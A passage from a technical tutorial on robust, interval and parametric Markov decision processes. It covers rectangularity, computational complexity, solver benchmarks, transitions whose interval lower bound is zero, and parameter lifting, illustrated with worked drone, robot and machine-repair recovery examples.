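In the early updates, the algorithm chooses the quick repair, which is more likely to succeed within a few steps. It switches only when the value of D has passed 0.96, which takes 64 updates. A program with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop at the 52nd update and recommend the wrong repair. So even a user who doesn't need a precise value can get the wrong policy by stopping early.

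### What nature may choose independently

The algorithm assumes that the choice of probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. This assumption is called *rectangularity* because the set of allowed models is then a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

Rectangularity keeps the problem manageable because an algorithm can minimise over the transition probabilities of one state at a time, and the worst choices for all states always fit together into a single worst model. Without it, making the outcome worse in one state might require making it better in another, so the algorithm would have to consider the whole model at once. Suilen and colleagues report that for discounted rewards, even calculating the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard without rectangularity, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently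 in every case.

The drawback is that the worst-case model may be impossible. Suppose a drone has strayed and must fly one leg south and then one leg north to return, and crashes if either leg fails. A north wind helps it on the southward leg and hinders it on the northward leg. Let *w*, an unknown number between 0 and 1, be the share of the time that the wind blows from the north; the rest of the time it blows from the south. The southward leg succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.09*w* and the northward leg with probability 0.99 − 0.09*w*. The drone returns with probability at least 0.891 for every value of *w*.

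An interval model records only that each leg succeeds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. The worst-case calculation uses 0.90 for both legs, as though the wind blew from the south on one and from the north on the other, and gives a recovery probability of 0.81. With a threshold of 0.85, the analyst would reject a drone that meets the threshold in any wind. The gap widens on longer journeys. For five such pairs of legs, the interval model gives a lower bound of 0.35, while the true worst case is 0.56.

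A shared cause makes the interval model pessimistic only when the value that is worst for one leg differs from the value that is worst for the other. If *w* were the strength of a gust that hinders both legs equally, a single value of *w* would be worst for both, and the interval model would give the exact worst-case recovery probability.

A pass can therefore be trusted even when the interval model ignores real connections between probabilities. Ignoring them only adds models to the set, and the worst case over a larger set cannot be better. A fail needs further checking because it may come from one of the added models. The analyst can check whether the worst-case probabilities could all hold at once. Meggendorfer and colleagues show how to extract these probabilities with no extra computation.

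A weaker version of the assumption, *s-rectangularity*, lets the probabilities of different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not the probabilities in different states. Suppose the agent has time to try only one of two repair tools, exactly one of which suits the fault. The first tool is the right one with probability *x*, which may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If nature can choose *x* based on the tool the agent picks, it can limit the chance of success to 0.1. If nature must set *x* first, the agent can pick a tool by tossing a coin and succeed with probability 0.5 whatever *x* is.

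Suilen and colleagues give a similar example in which the guaranteed reward rises from 55 to 75 when nature's choice of probabilities can't depend on the action. This version is usually more realistic for a fault, which does not depend on what the repairer is about to do. But it is harder to solve, and the best policy may have to be random, which some operators would find hard to defend.

Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, cover other compromises that use non-rectangular sets, including one called "lightning does not strike twice". In models of this kind, the true probabilities can differ from the estimates in only a limited number of places. That suits an engineer who believes a few of the estimates are badly wrong but doubts that all of them are.

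### How hard the problem is

Each update is fast, but the number of updates can be very large. For interval Markov chains, where the policy is already fixed, linear programming can instead find the worst-case value in time polynomial in the size of the model, according to a proof cited in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026).

Choosing a policy is harder. Pérez studies discounted rewards and sets of distributions described by linear inequalities, which include intervals. Given a policy, a computer can check in polynomial time whether its worst-case value passes a threshold, but it is unknown whether a computer can also find such a policy in polynomial time. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time method for finding one would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Theorists have long sought such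 an algorithm for parity games without success.

The proof relies on letting nature choose the next state freely, which amounts to using intervals from 0 to 1. The model is then an ordinary two-player game with nature as the opponent. The problem may well be easier when the intervals are narrow. For s-rectangular models, Pérez proves only that the problem is in PSPACE, meaning that a computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps not in a reasonable time.

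Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, get better results by holding the discount factor fixed. They analyse policy iteration, which calculates the worst-case value of the current policy, improves the policy wherever another action looks better, and repeats until nothing changes. The number of rounds is at most proportional to

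(number of states) · (number of actions) · log(1 − *a*)/log *a*,

where *a* is the discount factor. The last term is 1 for *a* = 0.5, about 458 for *a* = 0.99 and about 6,900 for *a* = 0.999. The bound therefore gets steadily worse as the discounted value approaches the ordinary recovery probability.

In their experiments, policy iteration needed far fewer rounds than the bound allows. On four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits. On a fifth, a chain they designed to be difficult, it grew in proportion to the number of states. Their main results use a discount factor of 0.5, at which a return after ten steps counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. This is very different from asking whether a system ever recovers, although they saw similar trends at the other discount factors they tried.

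The shape of the set also matters. An L1 ball contains every distribution whose probabilities differ from an estimate by at most a fixed total. Nature's choice is again a matter of sorting: it adds half of that total to the worst next state and takes the same amount away from the best ones. With an estimate of 0.1 for *r*, 0.9 for staying and 0 for *l*, and a total of 0.006, L gets 0.003 and *r* falls to 0.097, so the recovery probability is 0.97. (Not every shape lets nature use a next state whose estimate is zero.)

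Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, made such updates nearly as fast as those of an ordinary MDP and many orders of magnitude faster than linear programming. For polytopes, which are sets described by arbitrary linear inequalities, every update still requires solving a linear program.

An L2 ball limits the straight-line distance from the estimate. It has no corners, and the exact answer can involve square roots. Asadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether that answer passes a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem open since 1976. This doesn't matter in practice if six decimal places are enough.

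### Solvers and their speed

Software for these problems is fairly new. The 2023 comparison of verification tools by Andriushchenko and colleagues had a category for decisions under uncertainty, but it included no experiments.

Meggendorfer and colleagues have since built a solver that computes both sequences and stops when they are within one in a million of each other. It maximises or minimises a total reward, and the recovery probability can be expressed as one by giving the system a reward of 1 when it first enters the target set and nothing otherwise. They tested the solver on established benchmark models, with uncertainty added as intervals on some transitions or balls around all the distributions. They used an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, and the times exclude building the model.

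| Model | Uncertainty | States | Meggendorfer and colleagues | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake_swarm | intervals | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| frozenlake | intervals | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| firewire | intervals | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| brp | intervals | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |
| philosophers | balls | 93,068 | 7 s | not supported |
| rabin | balls | 668,836 | 45 s | not supported |
| csma | balls | 1,460,287 | 32 s | not supported |

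The guarantee adds little running time on the four interval models. The new solver was faster than PRISM on two of them and took about twice as long on the other two, although it computes a second sequence that PRISM does not. A third program, IntervalMDP.jl, ran out of memory while loading each model, perhaps because it needs every transition written out in full.

The number of states is a poor predictor of running time. The solver finished the csma model sooner than frozenlake, although csma has 65 times as many states. One likely reason is that the number of updates depends on how long a system can run before its outcome is decided, as it did for D.

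Older methods slowed down on much smaller models because they listed the corners of the set of allowed transition probabilities as moves of a second player. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one of these programs took 200 seconds just to build the game, while the new solver found the answer in 6 seconds. That test computed long-run average rewards, but listing the corners would be just as slow for recovery probabilities.

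An analyst whose million-state model resembles the benchmark models can therefore expect a worst-case answer within minutes. Meggendorfer and colleagues chose the intervals to test the software and did not estimate them from data, so the benchmarks are not evidence that the intervals are right.

Recovery may also depend on other people, such as an attacker who interferes with the repair. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends interval models to several agents who act at the same time. He and Parker have added the method to PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for games. When two agents have directly opposed goals, solving the interval version takes about as long as solving the same game with exact probabilities. He and Parker chose intervals because most other kinds of uncertainty quickly become intractable.

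Like PRISM, their method does not accept a lower bound of zero for *l*. That bound caused no problem in the disturbed system only because *r* is at least 0.08, so the system is certain to leave D eventually.

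## Intervals that may contain zero: when is recovery still certain?

Suppose the disturbance in D is a broken part, and the engineers don't know whether anyone still makes a replacement. They give *r* an interval from 0 to 0.12 and the probability of staying in D an interval from 0.88 to 1. They are sure this system cannot get lost, so *l* is zero. If *r* is 0, the system never leaves D, so the worst-case recovery probability is 0. If the lower bound on *r* were 0.0001, recovery would be certain, though it might take 10,000 steps on average.

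As in the two-state example, the answer changes abruptly because a transition appears or disappears. A transition with a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound is optional, because its probability can be zero, which removes it from the model. The analyst then no longer knows the model's graph, meaning which states can follow which.

With one disturbed state, nature would delete an optional return to N and keep an optional transition to L. In a larger model, the same transition between disturbed states can help a system that would otherwise be stuck or harm one that would otherwise return directly to N. What happens after that transition depends on which others nature has deleted. So the analyst cannot simply keep or drop all the optional transitions and then analyse the resulting graph.

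### Stable and unstable models

Bahmani and colleagues, in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval model stable if every transition with a positive upper bound also has a positive lower bound, and unstable otherwise. The disturbed system was already unstable when *l* had an interval from 0 to 0.003.

In a stable model, all of nature's choices give the same supports. To find out where recovery is certain, the analyst can therefore pick any probabilities within the bounds and treat the model as an ordinary MDP:

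1. Discard every state from which no path leads to the target set.
2. Delete every action that might lead to a discarded state.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Recovery is certain from the states that remain, even if nature changes the probabilities at every step. If *p* is the smallest positive lower bound and the model has *n* states, the agent can always follow a path to the target of at most *n* steps, which succeeds with probability at least *p*^*n*. This bound may be tiny, but it is the same for every attempt, so the probability that all attempts fail approaches zero as the agent keeps trying.

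In an unstable model, the problem becomes a game in which the agent picks an action, nature picks the probabilities, and chance determines the next state. Bahmani and colleagues construct this game explicitly, with a separate position for every corner of every set of allowed distributions. Listing the corners can take exponential time, while the graph analysis of a stable model takes polynomial time.

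Their hardness results matter less for recovery than for more complicated requirements. The results cover any requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about infinite runs such as "the system returns to N again and again". For unstable models, deciding whether an agent can meet such a requirement with certainty takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. But the proof that no faster method exists uses ordinary MDPs, which have no intervals. The difficulty comes from translating complicated requirements, and "the system eventually returns" is about as simple as a requirement can be.

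Repeated recovery can be trickier than a single recovery, as one of their examples shows when retold as a story about a machine. The operator wants the machine to be in working order again and again, forever. If the operator replaces it now, there is a 1/3 probability of getting a machine that never fails and a 2/3 probability of getting a wreck. If the operator keeps running it, it works until it breaks down, and the probability of a breakdown may be anything from 0 to 1. After a breakdown, there is a 2/3 probability of ending up with the machine that never fails and a 1/3 probability of ending up with a wreck.

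The usual method for MDPs first finds the states from which success is certain and then maximises the probability of reaching them. Here the only such state is the one with the machine that never fails. Running the old machine does not guarantee reaching that state, because nature might never allow a breakdown. The method therefore selects replacement, which succeeds with probability 1/3. But if the old machine never breaks down, it works forever, which is what the operator wants. Running it guarantees success with probability 2/3.

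The usual method is correct for stable models. It is also correct for a single recovery in an unstable model, because the system succeeds as soon as it reaches the target set, and the target states are among those where success is certain.

### Which transitions nature can delete

A lower bound of zero does not always let nature delete the transition, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, gives an exact test for models without an agent. A set of transitions from a state is *valid* if nature can give positive probability to all of them and zero to the rest. This is possible exactly when two conditions hold:

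- Every transition outside the set has an interval that contains zero.
- The upper bounds of the transitions in the set add up to more than 1, or to exactly 1 if all of them can reach their upper bounds.

Suppose the disturbed system has *l* between 0 and 0.003 and a probability of staying between 0.87 and 0.93, but *r* lies between 0 and 0.12. For a return to N to be impossible, staying and getting lost would have to account for all the probability. Their upper bounds add up to only 0.933, so *r* must be at least 0.067. The engineers' interval for *r* allowed for a return being impossible, but their other bounds already ruled that out. Course slides from the team behind PRISM recommend tightening intervals by raising each lower bound to 1 minus the sum of the other upper bounds wherever that is higher. This is worth doing before deciding whether a model is stable.

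If the upper bound on staying is 1 instead, nature can delete both exits and trap the system in D.

### Four questions about a chain

Sproston asks whether the recovery probability is 0 for every choice of transition probabilities within the intervals, 0 for some choice, 1 for some choice, or 1 for every choice. A safety guarantee requires it to be 1 for every choice. If no choice gives a probability of 1, better estimates within the same intervals will never make recovery certain, so the engineers should change the system instead of collecting more data.

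Recovery is impossible for every choice if there is no path to the target set even when all the optional transitions exist. To find the states where nature can make recovery impossible by some choice, the algorithm works backwards from the target set:

1. Start with the target set.
2. Add each state from which nature cannot avoid giving the set a positive probability at the next step.
3. Repeat until there are no more states to add.

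Nature can completely prevent recovery from the states that are left out. In step 2, nature can avoid the set only if all the transitions into it are optional and the transitions that lead elsewhere form a valid set. A state with 20 next states, each with an interval from 0 to 1, has 1,048,575 valid sets, but the algorithm needs to check only the set of all transitions that lead elsewhere. If any smaller set of those transitions is valid, the full set is too.

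Recovery is certain for every fixed choice if no path that avoids the target set leads to a state where nature can prevent recovery. The search for such a path again includes all optional transitions. If one exists, nature can keep the transitions along it and delete those that would help the system afterwards. The kept and deleted transitions start from different states, so a single choice of probabilities can do both.

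The remaining question is whether some choice of probabilities makes recovery certain. Answering it requires a nested search for states from which a favorable choice can bring the system closer to the target without risk of entering a state already ruled out. All four algorithms run in polynomial time.

### Probabilities that change while the system waits

So far, whether the probabilities stay fixed or can change at each visit has made little difference. It matters when the engineers know that a transition is possible but have no lower limit above 0 on its probability. For example, they may know that a spare part exists somewhere in the world. The interval for *r* should then run from 0 to 0.12, excluding 0. Sproston's algorithms accept such open intervals.

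If nature chooses *r* only once, it must pick a positive value, and the system eventually recovers however small that value is. If nature can choose again at each visit, it can keep lowering *r*. In Sproston's example, the *i*-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^*i*, so the probability that every attempt fails is 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, or about 0.29. The system therefore recovers with probability of only about 0.71, even though each attempt has a positive probability of success.

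| What the engineers know about *r* | Nature chooses once | Nature chooses at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| It is at least 0.0001 | Recovery is certain | Recovery is certain |
| It is positive, with no known minimum | Recovery is certain | Recovery is not certain |
| It may be zero | Recovery is not certain | Recovery is not certain |

In the middle row, nature can push the recovery probability below the example's value, and arbitrarily close to 0, by starting with a much smaller probability and halving it each time. So the same interval satisfies every threshold under one reading and no positive threshold under the other.

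The answers to the other three questions are the same under both readings. To check whether recovery is certain under a changing nature, Sproston looks for groups of states outside the target set where nature can hold the system with positive probability. The system must be able to move between all the states in the group, every transition out of the group must have an interval with lower endpoint zero, included or not, and in each state the upper bounds of the transitions that stay inside must add up to at least 1. Recovery is certain exactly when no path leads to such a group without passing through the target. This test also takes polynomial time.

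In an expanded version under the same title, Sproston (2023) adds that nature needs unlimited memory to do this. With finite memory, it can use only finitely many different probabilities, so one of them is the smallest. Repeated attempts with at least that probability of success eventually succeed.

This helps analysts decide which reading fits a real system. Choosing once suits a quantity that is unknown but stays constant during recovery, such as the share of faulty parts in a sealed batch. Choosing at each visit suits repair chances that fall as stocks run down, staff leave or corrosion spreads. If the equipment passes through a few grades of wear, analysts can model each grade as a state with its own constant probability of repair. If the last grade is beyond repair, it then appears in the model as a lost state.

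When the success probabilities decay with no positive lower bound, and no single attempt is sure to succeed, recovery is certain exactly when the probabilities sum to infinity over all attempts. For example, if the *i*-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(*i* + 1), recovery is certain, although the average wait is infinite. If it succeeds with probability 1/(*i* + 1)², the sum is finite, and the system recovers with probability 1/2.

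If *r* decays slowly, its sum may be finite but still large enough for most purposes. Suppose *r* starts at 0.1 in a system that cannot get lost. If *r* falls by 1% at each step, the probability of never recovering is about 0.00003. The recovery probability is 0.87 if *r* falls by 5% at each step and 0.64 if it falls by 10%. An engineer who measured *r* as 0.1 on fresh faults would expect certain recovery in all three cases.

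The PRISM slides call the two readings static and dynamic uncertainty and describe the choice between them as a modelling decision. They note that dynamic uncertainty is often unrealistic but gives a safe bound. When recovery has no deadline and the intervals are closed, both readings give the same worst case.

Even with closed, positive intervals, it can matter whether a probability stays fixed or changes between steps if the system must return at a set time. In an example from the slides, the system must reach its goal in exactly two steps. Repeating one action succeeds if the system stays put on the first step and moves on the second, and the probability of staying put lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If this probability is the same on both steps, the action succeeds with probability at least 0.24. If it can change, the guarantee drops to 0.16. Another action succeeds with probability 0.2 in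 both cases, so it is the better choice only if the probability can change.

### Certain recovery when an agent chooses the actions

*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for models with an agent, without assuming that the supports are fixed. Its algorithm avoids writing out the game. It only needs to check, for each state, whether the agent has an action that gives a given set of states a positive probability at the next step whatever nature does, and whether nature can do the same whatever the agent does. Both checks take polynomial time for intervals and several other forms of uncertainty.

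The algorithm first works backwards from the target set to find every state from which the agent can force a positive probability of recovery. If it finds every state in the model, recovery is certain from all of them. Otherwise, it discards the states it didn't find, along with every state from which nature can force a positive probability of reaching them. It also deletes any action that might lead to a discarded state, then starts again on the smaller model.

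Suppose the agent in D can order a new part or weld the old one. Ordering returns the system with a probability between 0 and 0.12 per step and never loses it. Welding returns it with a probability between 0.02 and 0.03 and loses it with a probability between 0 and 0.0005. In the first round, D passes because welding always has some chance of success. The algorithm discards L, since nothing leads back from there, and deletes welding because it might lead to L. In the second round, only ordering is left, and its chance of success may be zero, so the algorithm also discards D, which means recovery is not certain. If welding could never lose the system, D would pass and the agent should weld.

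In this analysis, nature may change its choice at every visit, but it cannot use the strategy from Sproston's example because Asadi and colleagues assume that the sets of allowed distributions are closed. If every allowed probability of progress is positive, the smallest one is too, and nature cannot go below it. An engineer who knows only that *r* is positive cannot specify exactly that, because the set of positive values is not closed, so the cautious option is to set the lower bound to zero.

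The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so deciding whether a single recovery is certain doesn't require the exponential game. The experiments included models with thousands of states. Most of this work is new. According to *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026), the closest earlier method for temporal-logic requirements dates from 2012. That method assumed constant supports and only approximated the probabilities, whereas the 2026 method computes them exactly.

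### Are learned models stable?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent builds a model of its surroundings from its own experience. Bahmani and colleagues argue that stability is natural for such models because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger had made a similar point in 2008, that an observed transition must have a positive probability even if nobody knows a positive lower bound for it.

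This is true of the transitions that the agent has observed. Stability also requires the upper bound of every other transition to be zero, and experience alone cannot justify that. After 1,000 steps from D without a loss, a learned model that contains only observed transitions has an interval of 0.08 to 0.12 for *r* and no transition to L. This model is stable, and analysing it gives the same wrong answer as the naive model, that recovery is certain, even though the listed transitions now have intervals. If the modellers add a transition to L with an upper bound of 0.003, they have no grounds for a positive lower bound, so the model becomes unstable.

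The paper's appendix shows how much stability depends on prior knowledge. It compares two methods of dividing a continuous system into regions and estimating the probabilities of moving between them. The first is for systems with known linear equations of motion and random noise of an unknown kind. The equations determine which transitions exist, and with enough samples every interval for an existing transition excludes zero. The second is for systems with unknown equations but a known limit on how sharply their behaviour can change between nearby states. This method has to include regions that the system might reach but no sample has entered, so some of its intervals contain zero.

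The stable models in the experiments of Bahmani and colleagues came from abstractions of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 14.9 million transitions, and the graph analysis took little time compared with calculating the probabilities. Anyone who knows the equations of motion this well can benefit from that speed. But if an agent has merely not seen a transition yet, calling its model stable assumes something the data do not show.

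### What the software does with a zero

PRISM's manual has two pages on interval models, both called *Uncertain Models*. They explain how to enter intervals and request the best or worst case, but don't mention lower bounds of zero. The course slides do mention zero lower bounds, and they assume that every interval model is stable.

The slides also explain that PRISM's method reuses the graph analysis for ordinary MDPs to find the states with recovery probability 0 or 1 before it calculates the others. That analysis treats every listed transition as present, so for the system with the broken part it would give D a recovery probability of 1, while the worst case is 0.

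Not all programs make this assumption. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) includes a transition with an interval from 0 to 0.5 in its example model. The program uses value iteration from below, which gives the correct worst case of 0 for the broken part but generally cannot prove that recovery is certain. Proving certainty requires a graph algorithm that allows for optional transitions.

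PRISM users can avoid the restriction by replacing each zero with a small positive number. PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone* does this with a minimum of 0.0001 for every interval, and the slides use a similar minimum for intervals learned from data. For a harmful transition, the replacement doesn't change the worst case, because nature picks the upper bound. For a helpful transition, it can change the answer completely, as in the system with the broken part. An analyst who uses such a minimum should check whether the result still holds when nature can give the altered transitions probability zero.

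## Parametric models: unknown quantities shared between transitions

A robot has strayed to a junction, D₁, where a left turn leads home. A right turn takes it to a second junction, D₂, where only a right turn leads home and a left turn leads over a cliff. The steering has an unknown bias, so the robot turns left with the same probability *p* at every junction. It gets home directly with probability *p*, and by way of D₂ with probability (1 − *p*) · (1 − *p*). The recovery probability from D₁ is therefore

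1 − *p* + *p*².

If tests show only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the recovery probability is still at least 0.75, because the formula is lowest at *p* = 0.5. An interval model gives a much lower bound. It lets the probability of turning for home vary independently between 0.1 and 0.9 at each junction. In the worst case it is 0.1 at both, and the recovery probability is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. The robot would then have to turn left 10% of the time at D₁ and 90% of the time at D₂.

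The drone in a changing wind had the same problem, but its bound fell only from 0.891 to 0.81. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, object to interval models for this reason. They call it unrealistic for a coin's bias to depend on the memory of the agent who flips it, as such models allow.

A parametric Markov chain or MDP keeps the connection by using the same *p* at both junctions. Its transition probabilities are polynomials in the parameters, such as *p* or 1 − *p*. A *region* is a set of parameter values, usually a range for each parameter. An analyst may verify that the system meets a threshold for every value in the region, or look for some value for which it does. The second task arises when engineers can set the parameter, for example by adjusting the steering.

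### From a model to a formula

The robot's formula was easy to find because the robot visits each junction at most once. Suppose instead that a left turn at D₂ leads over the cliff only half of the time and otherwise takes the robot back to D₁. *State elimination* handles such loops by removing states until only the start and the final outcomes remain:

1. Remove D₂ by replacing the paths through it with direct transitions from D₁. D₁ then leads home with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)², over the cliff with probability *p*(1 − *p*)/2, and back to itself with probability *p*(1 − *p*)/2.
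2. Remove the loop at D₁ by dividing the first two probabilities by 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is the probability of leaving D₁. Going round the loop only delays the outcome, because the robot cannot circle forever.

The recovery probability is now

2(1 − *p* + *p*²) / (2 − *p* + *p*²),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it is about 0.857. The same two operations turn any parametric chain into a ratio of two polynomials. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, credit the method to Daws, who published it in 2004. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, also list a 2011 paper by Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang among the original work on such formulas.

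An engineer can use the formula to try any value of *p* without analysing the model again. But the formula can be very long. An example from Jansen and colleagues applies to a system that must pass *n* checks in a row to recover, where check *i* fails with its own unknown probability *x*ᵢ. The recovery probability is (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ), which has 2^*n* terms when multiplied out, or more than a billion for 30 checks.

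Keeping the brackets solves the problem in this example, but no trick works for every model. Computing the formula takes time exponential in the number of parameters but polynomial in the number of states, so a large model with few parameters is often manageable. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, a program took 90 seconds to find a formula with 4,640 terms. For a network with 76 variables and 200 parameters, the formula had about 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds. The order in which the program removes states also matters a great deal, and programs choose it by rules of thumb.

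### Parameter lifting

Quatmann and colleagues avoid the formula altogether with a method they call *parameter lifting*:

1. Give each state its own copy of the parameter. The robot then turns left with probability *p*₁ at D₁ and *p*₂ at D₂.
2. Let nature set each copy to the lowest or the highest value in the region. This turns the chain into an MDP in which nature is the agent.
3. Find nature's best policy with a standard MDP algorithm. The result is a lower bound on the recovery probability for the whole region.

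For the robot, nature has four policies.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Recovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Only the first two rows describe a possible robot, but the bound comes from the third row. The bound is 0.19, the same as in the interval model.

Nature needs only the two extreme values because each copy occurs in a single state. With the other copies fixed, the recovery probability is a ratio of two linear functions of the remaining copy. Such a ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant across the region, so its lowest value is at one end. This argument requires that no parameter appear squared or to a higher power in a transition probability, which Quatmann and colleagues say is true of all the models on a standard benchmark website.

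If the bound is too low to be useful, the analyst splits the region and repeats the calculation for each piece. For *p* between 0.1 and 0.5, the worst case is *p*₁ = 0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.5, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. The half from 0.5 to 0.9 also gives 0.55. Every possible robot has a value of *p* in one of these halves, so the recovery probability is at least 0.55.

| Equal pieces | Lower bound on the recovery probability |
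|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.725 |

A program needs to split only the pieces that fail. For a threshold of 0.7, the pieces from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9 pass once the range is split into four, and the whole proof takes 11 calculations. A threshold of 0.8 needs no splitting, since a single calculation at *p* = 0.5 gives 0.75, which refutes the claim. Splitting can never prove a threshold of exactly 0.75, because the bound for any piece that contains 0.5 falls slightly short.

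When an agent also chooses actions, step 2 produces a game between the agent and nature. Standard algorithms can solve it, though the theoretical complexity is higher than for an MDP.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of parameters. Halving the range of each of ten parameters, for example, produces 1,024 pieces. Quatmann and colleagues ran parameter lifting until it had classified 95% of the parameter values as passing or failing. An anonymity protocol model with 45 million states and two parameters needed 119 pieces and 49 minutes. A file-transfer protocol model with only 1,304 states but four parameters needed about 1.25 million pieces and 27 minutes.

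Heck and colleagues reduce the splitting by simplifying the model first. In the original robot example, without the loop, their method would remove D₂ as state elimination does, so that D₁ leads directly home with probability 1 − *p* + *p*². This polynomial ranges from 0.75 to 0.91 over the region, and one calculation gives the exact worst case. The original form of parameter lifting could not use the simplified model because it lets nature choose only the ends of the region, where the polynomial equals 0.91, and the minimum lies in the middle. Heck and colleagues therefore replace the MDP with an interval model and calculate the full range of each polynomial.

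They merge only transitions that depend on the same parameter and form no loop, so the polynomials usually stay small enough to handle. In their tests, the simplification never increased the number of pieces. One benchmark with 100 parameters needed a single piece and took less than two seconds, whereas without the simplification the program reached its one-hour time limit on a version with five parameters. On some other models, the simplification took longer than the splitting it avoided.

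### How hard it is to find suitable values

Junges and colleagues prove that deciding whether some parameter values give a recovery probability that meets a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables equals zero anywhere. Such problems are ETR-complete (complete for the existential theory of the reals), which makes them at least as hard as any problem in NP, and they belong to PSPACE. Heck and colleagues point out that verifying every value in a region is correspondingly hard, whereas verifying an interval chain takes polynomial time.

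The proof turns a question about a polynomial into a question about a chain. Jansen and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether *y* − 2*x*²*y* can be at least 5. A probability cannot be negative, so they first rewrite the polynomial with factors such as 1 − *x* until the only minus sign outside the brackets belongs to a constant:

*y* − 2*x*²*y* = 2(1 − *x*)*xy* + 2(1 − *x*)*y* + 2(1 − *y*) + *y* − 2.

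Adding 2 to both sides of the inequality and dividing by 8 leaves four terms with coefficients 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Each term becomes a path in the chain. The first transition enters the path with probability equal to the term's coefficient, and each later transition has one of the term's factors as its probability. With the remaining probability of 1/8, the first transition leads to a lost state. The polynomial is at least 5 for some *x* and *y* between 0 and 1 exactly when the chain can reach its target with probability at least 7/8. This chain has no loops, and after the first transition its probabilities are only *x*, *y*, 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*, so even models as simple as the robot's can be hard to verify.

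The problem gets harder as the number of parameters grows. If that number is fixed, the problem is solvable in polynomial time for Markov chains and is in NP for MDPs. In practice, Jansen and colleagues put the limit of ordinary parameter lifting at about 15 parameters, unless the connections between transitions have little effect. Finding one good value is often much easier than verifying a region, because a program can guess a value, then repeatedly check and improve it. Such searches can handle thousands of parameters, but a failed search does not prove that no good value exists.

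### Parameters that reach 0 or 1

The original form of parameter lifting works only for *graph-preserving* regions, where the same transitions exist for every parameter value. The robot's region from 0.1 to 0.9 is graph-preserving, but a region from 0 to 1 is not, because the transition from D₁ to D₂ disappears at *p* = 1.

For the robot on the cliff path, the recovery probability rises smoothly to 1 as *p* approaches either end of its range. Jansen and colleagues note that the formula for a chain without loops is always continuous. In a chain with loops, the probability can jump. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the probability of reaching the target is *p* for every *p* below 1 but 0 at *p* = 1. A cautious robot could behave this way if it waits with probability *p* at each step and, when it finally moves, gets home with probability *p* and is otherwise lost. Raising *p* makes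 a safe return more likely as long as *p* stays below 1, but at *p* = 1 the robot never moves, so it never gets home.

State elimination gives the wrong answer at *p* = 1. The robot gets home with probability (1 − *p*) · *p* at each step and stays where it is with probability *p*, so removing the loop gives (1 − *p*) · *p*/(1 − *p*). This expression divides by zero at *p* = 1, but cancelling the common factor leaves *p*, which equals 1 there, although the true recovery probability is 0.

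Analysts often avoid such points by trimming the region, much as PRISM users replace a lower bound of zero with a small positive number. Quatmann and colleagues, for example, let each parameter run from 0.00001 to 0.99999 in their experiments. For the cautious robot, the worst case is 0.9 over the region from 0.9 to 0.99999, but it drops to 0 if the region extends to 1. The trimmed region is therefore safe only if neither a software fault nor anything else could freeze the robot.

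Treating a shared parameter as independent at each transition can also hide the fact that recovery is certain. Suppose there is no cliff, and a left turn at D₂ always takes the first robot back to D₁. The robot is then certain to get home for any *p* from 0 to 1. At *p* = 0 it turns right twice, at *p* = 1 it turns left once, and in between it eventually turns left at D₁ or right at D₂. But if nature can choose *p* separately at each junction, it can send the robot right at D₁ and left at D₂ forever, so the lower bound on the probability of getting home is 0.

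Heck and colleagues show that splitting the parameter region once can fix the lower bound in an example of this kind. When *p* is at most 0.5, the robot gets home with probability at least 0.5 whenever it is at D₂, and when *p* is at least 0.5, the same is true at D₁. Nature cannot trap the robot in either half, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 1. Their program can handle these regions because it merges end components even where nature, rather than the agent, can keep the system inside them. Nature may then let the system leave the merged state or keep it there forever.

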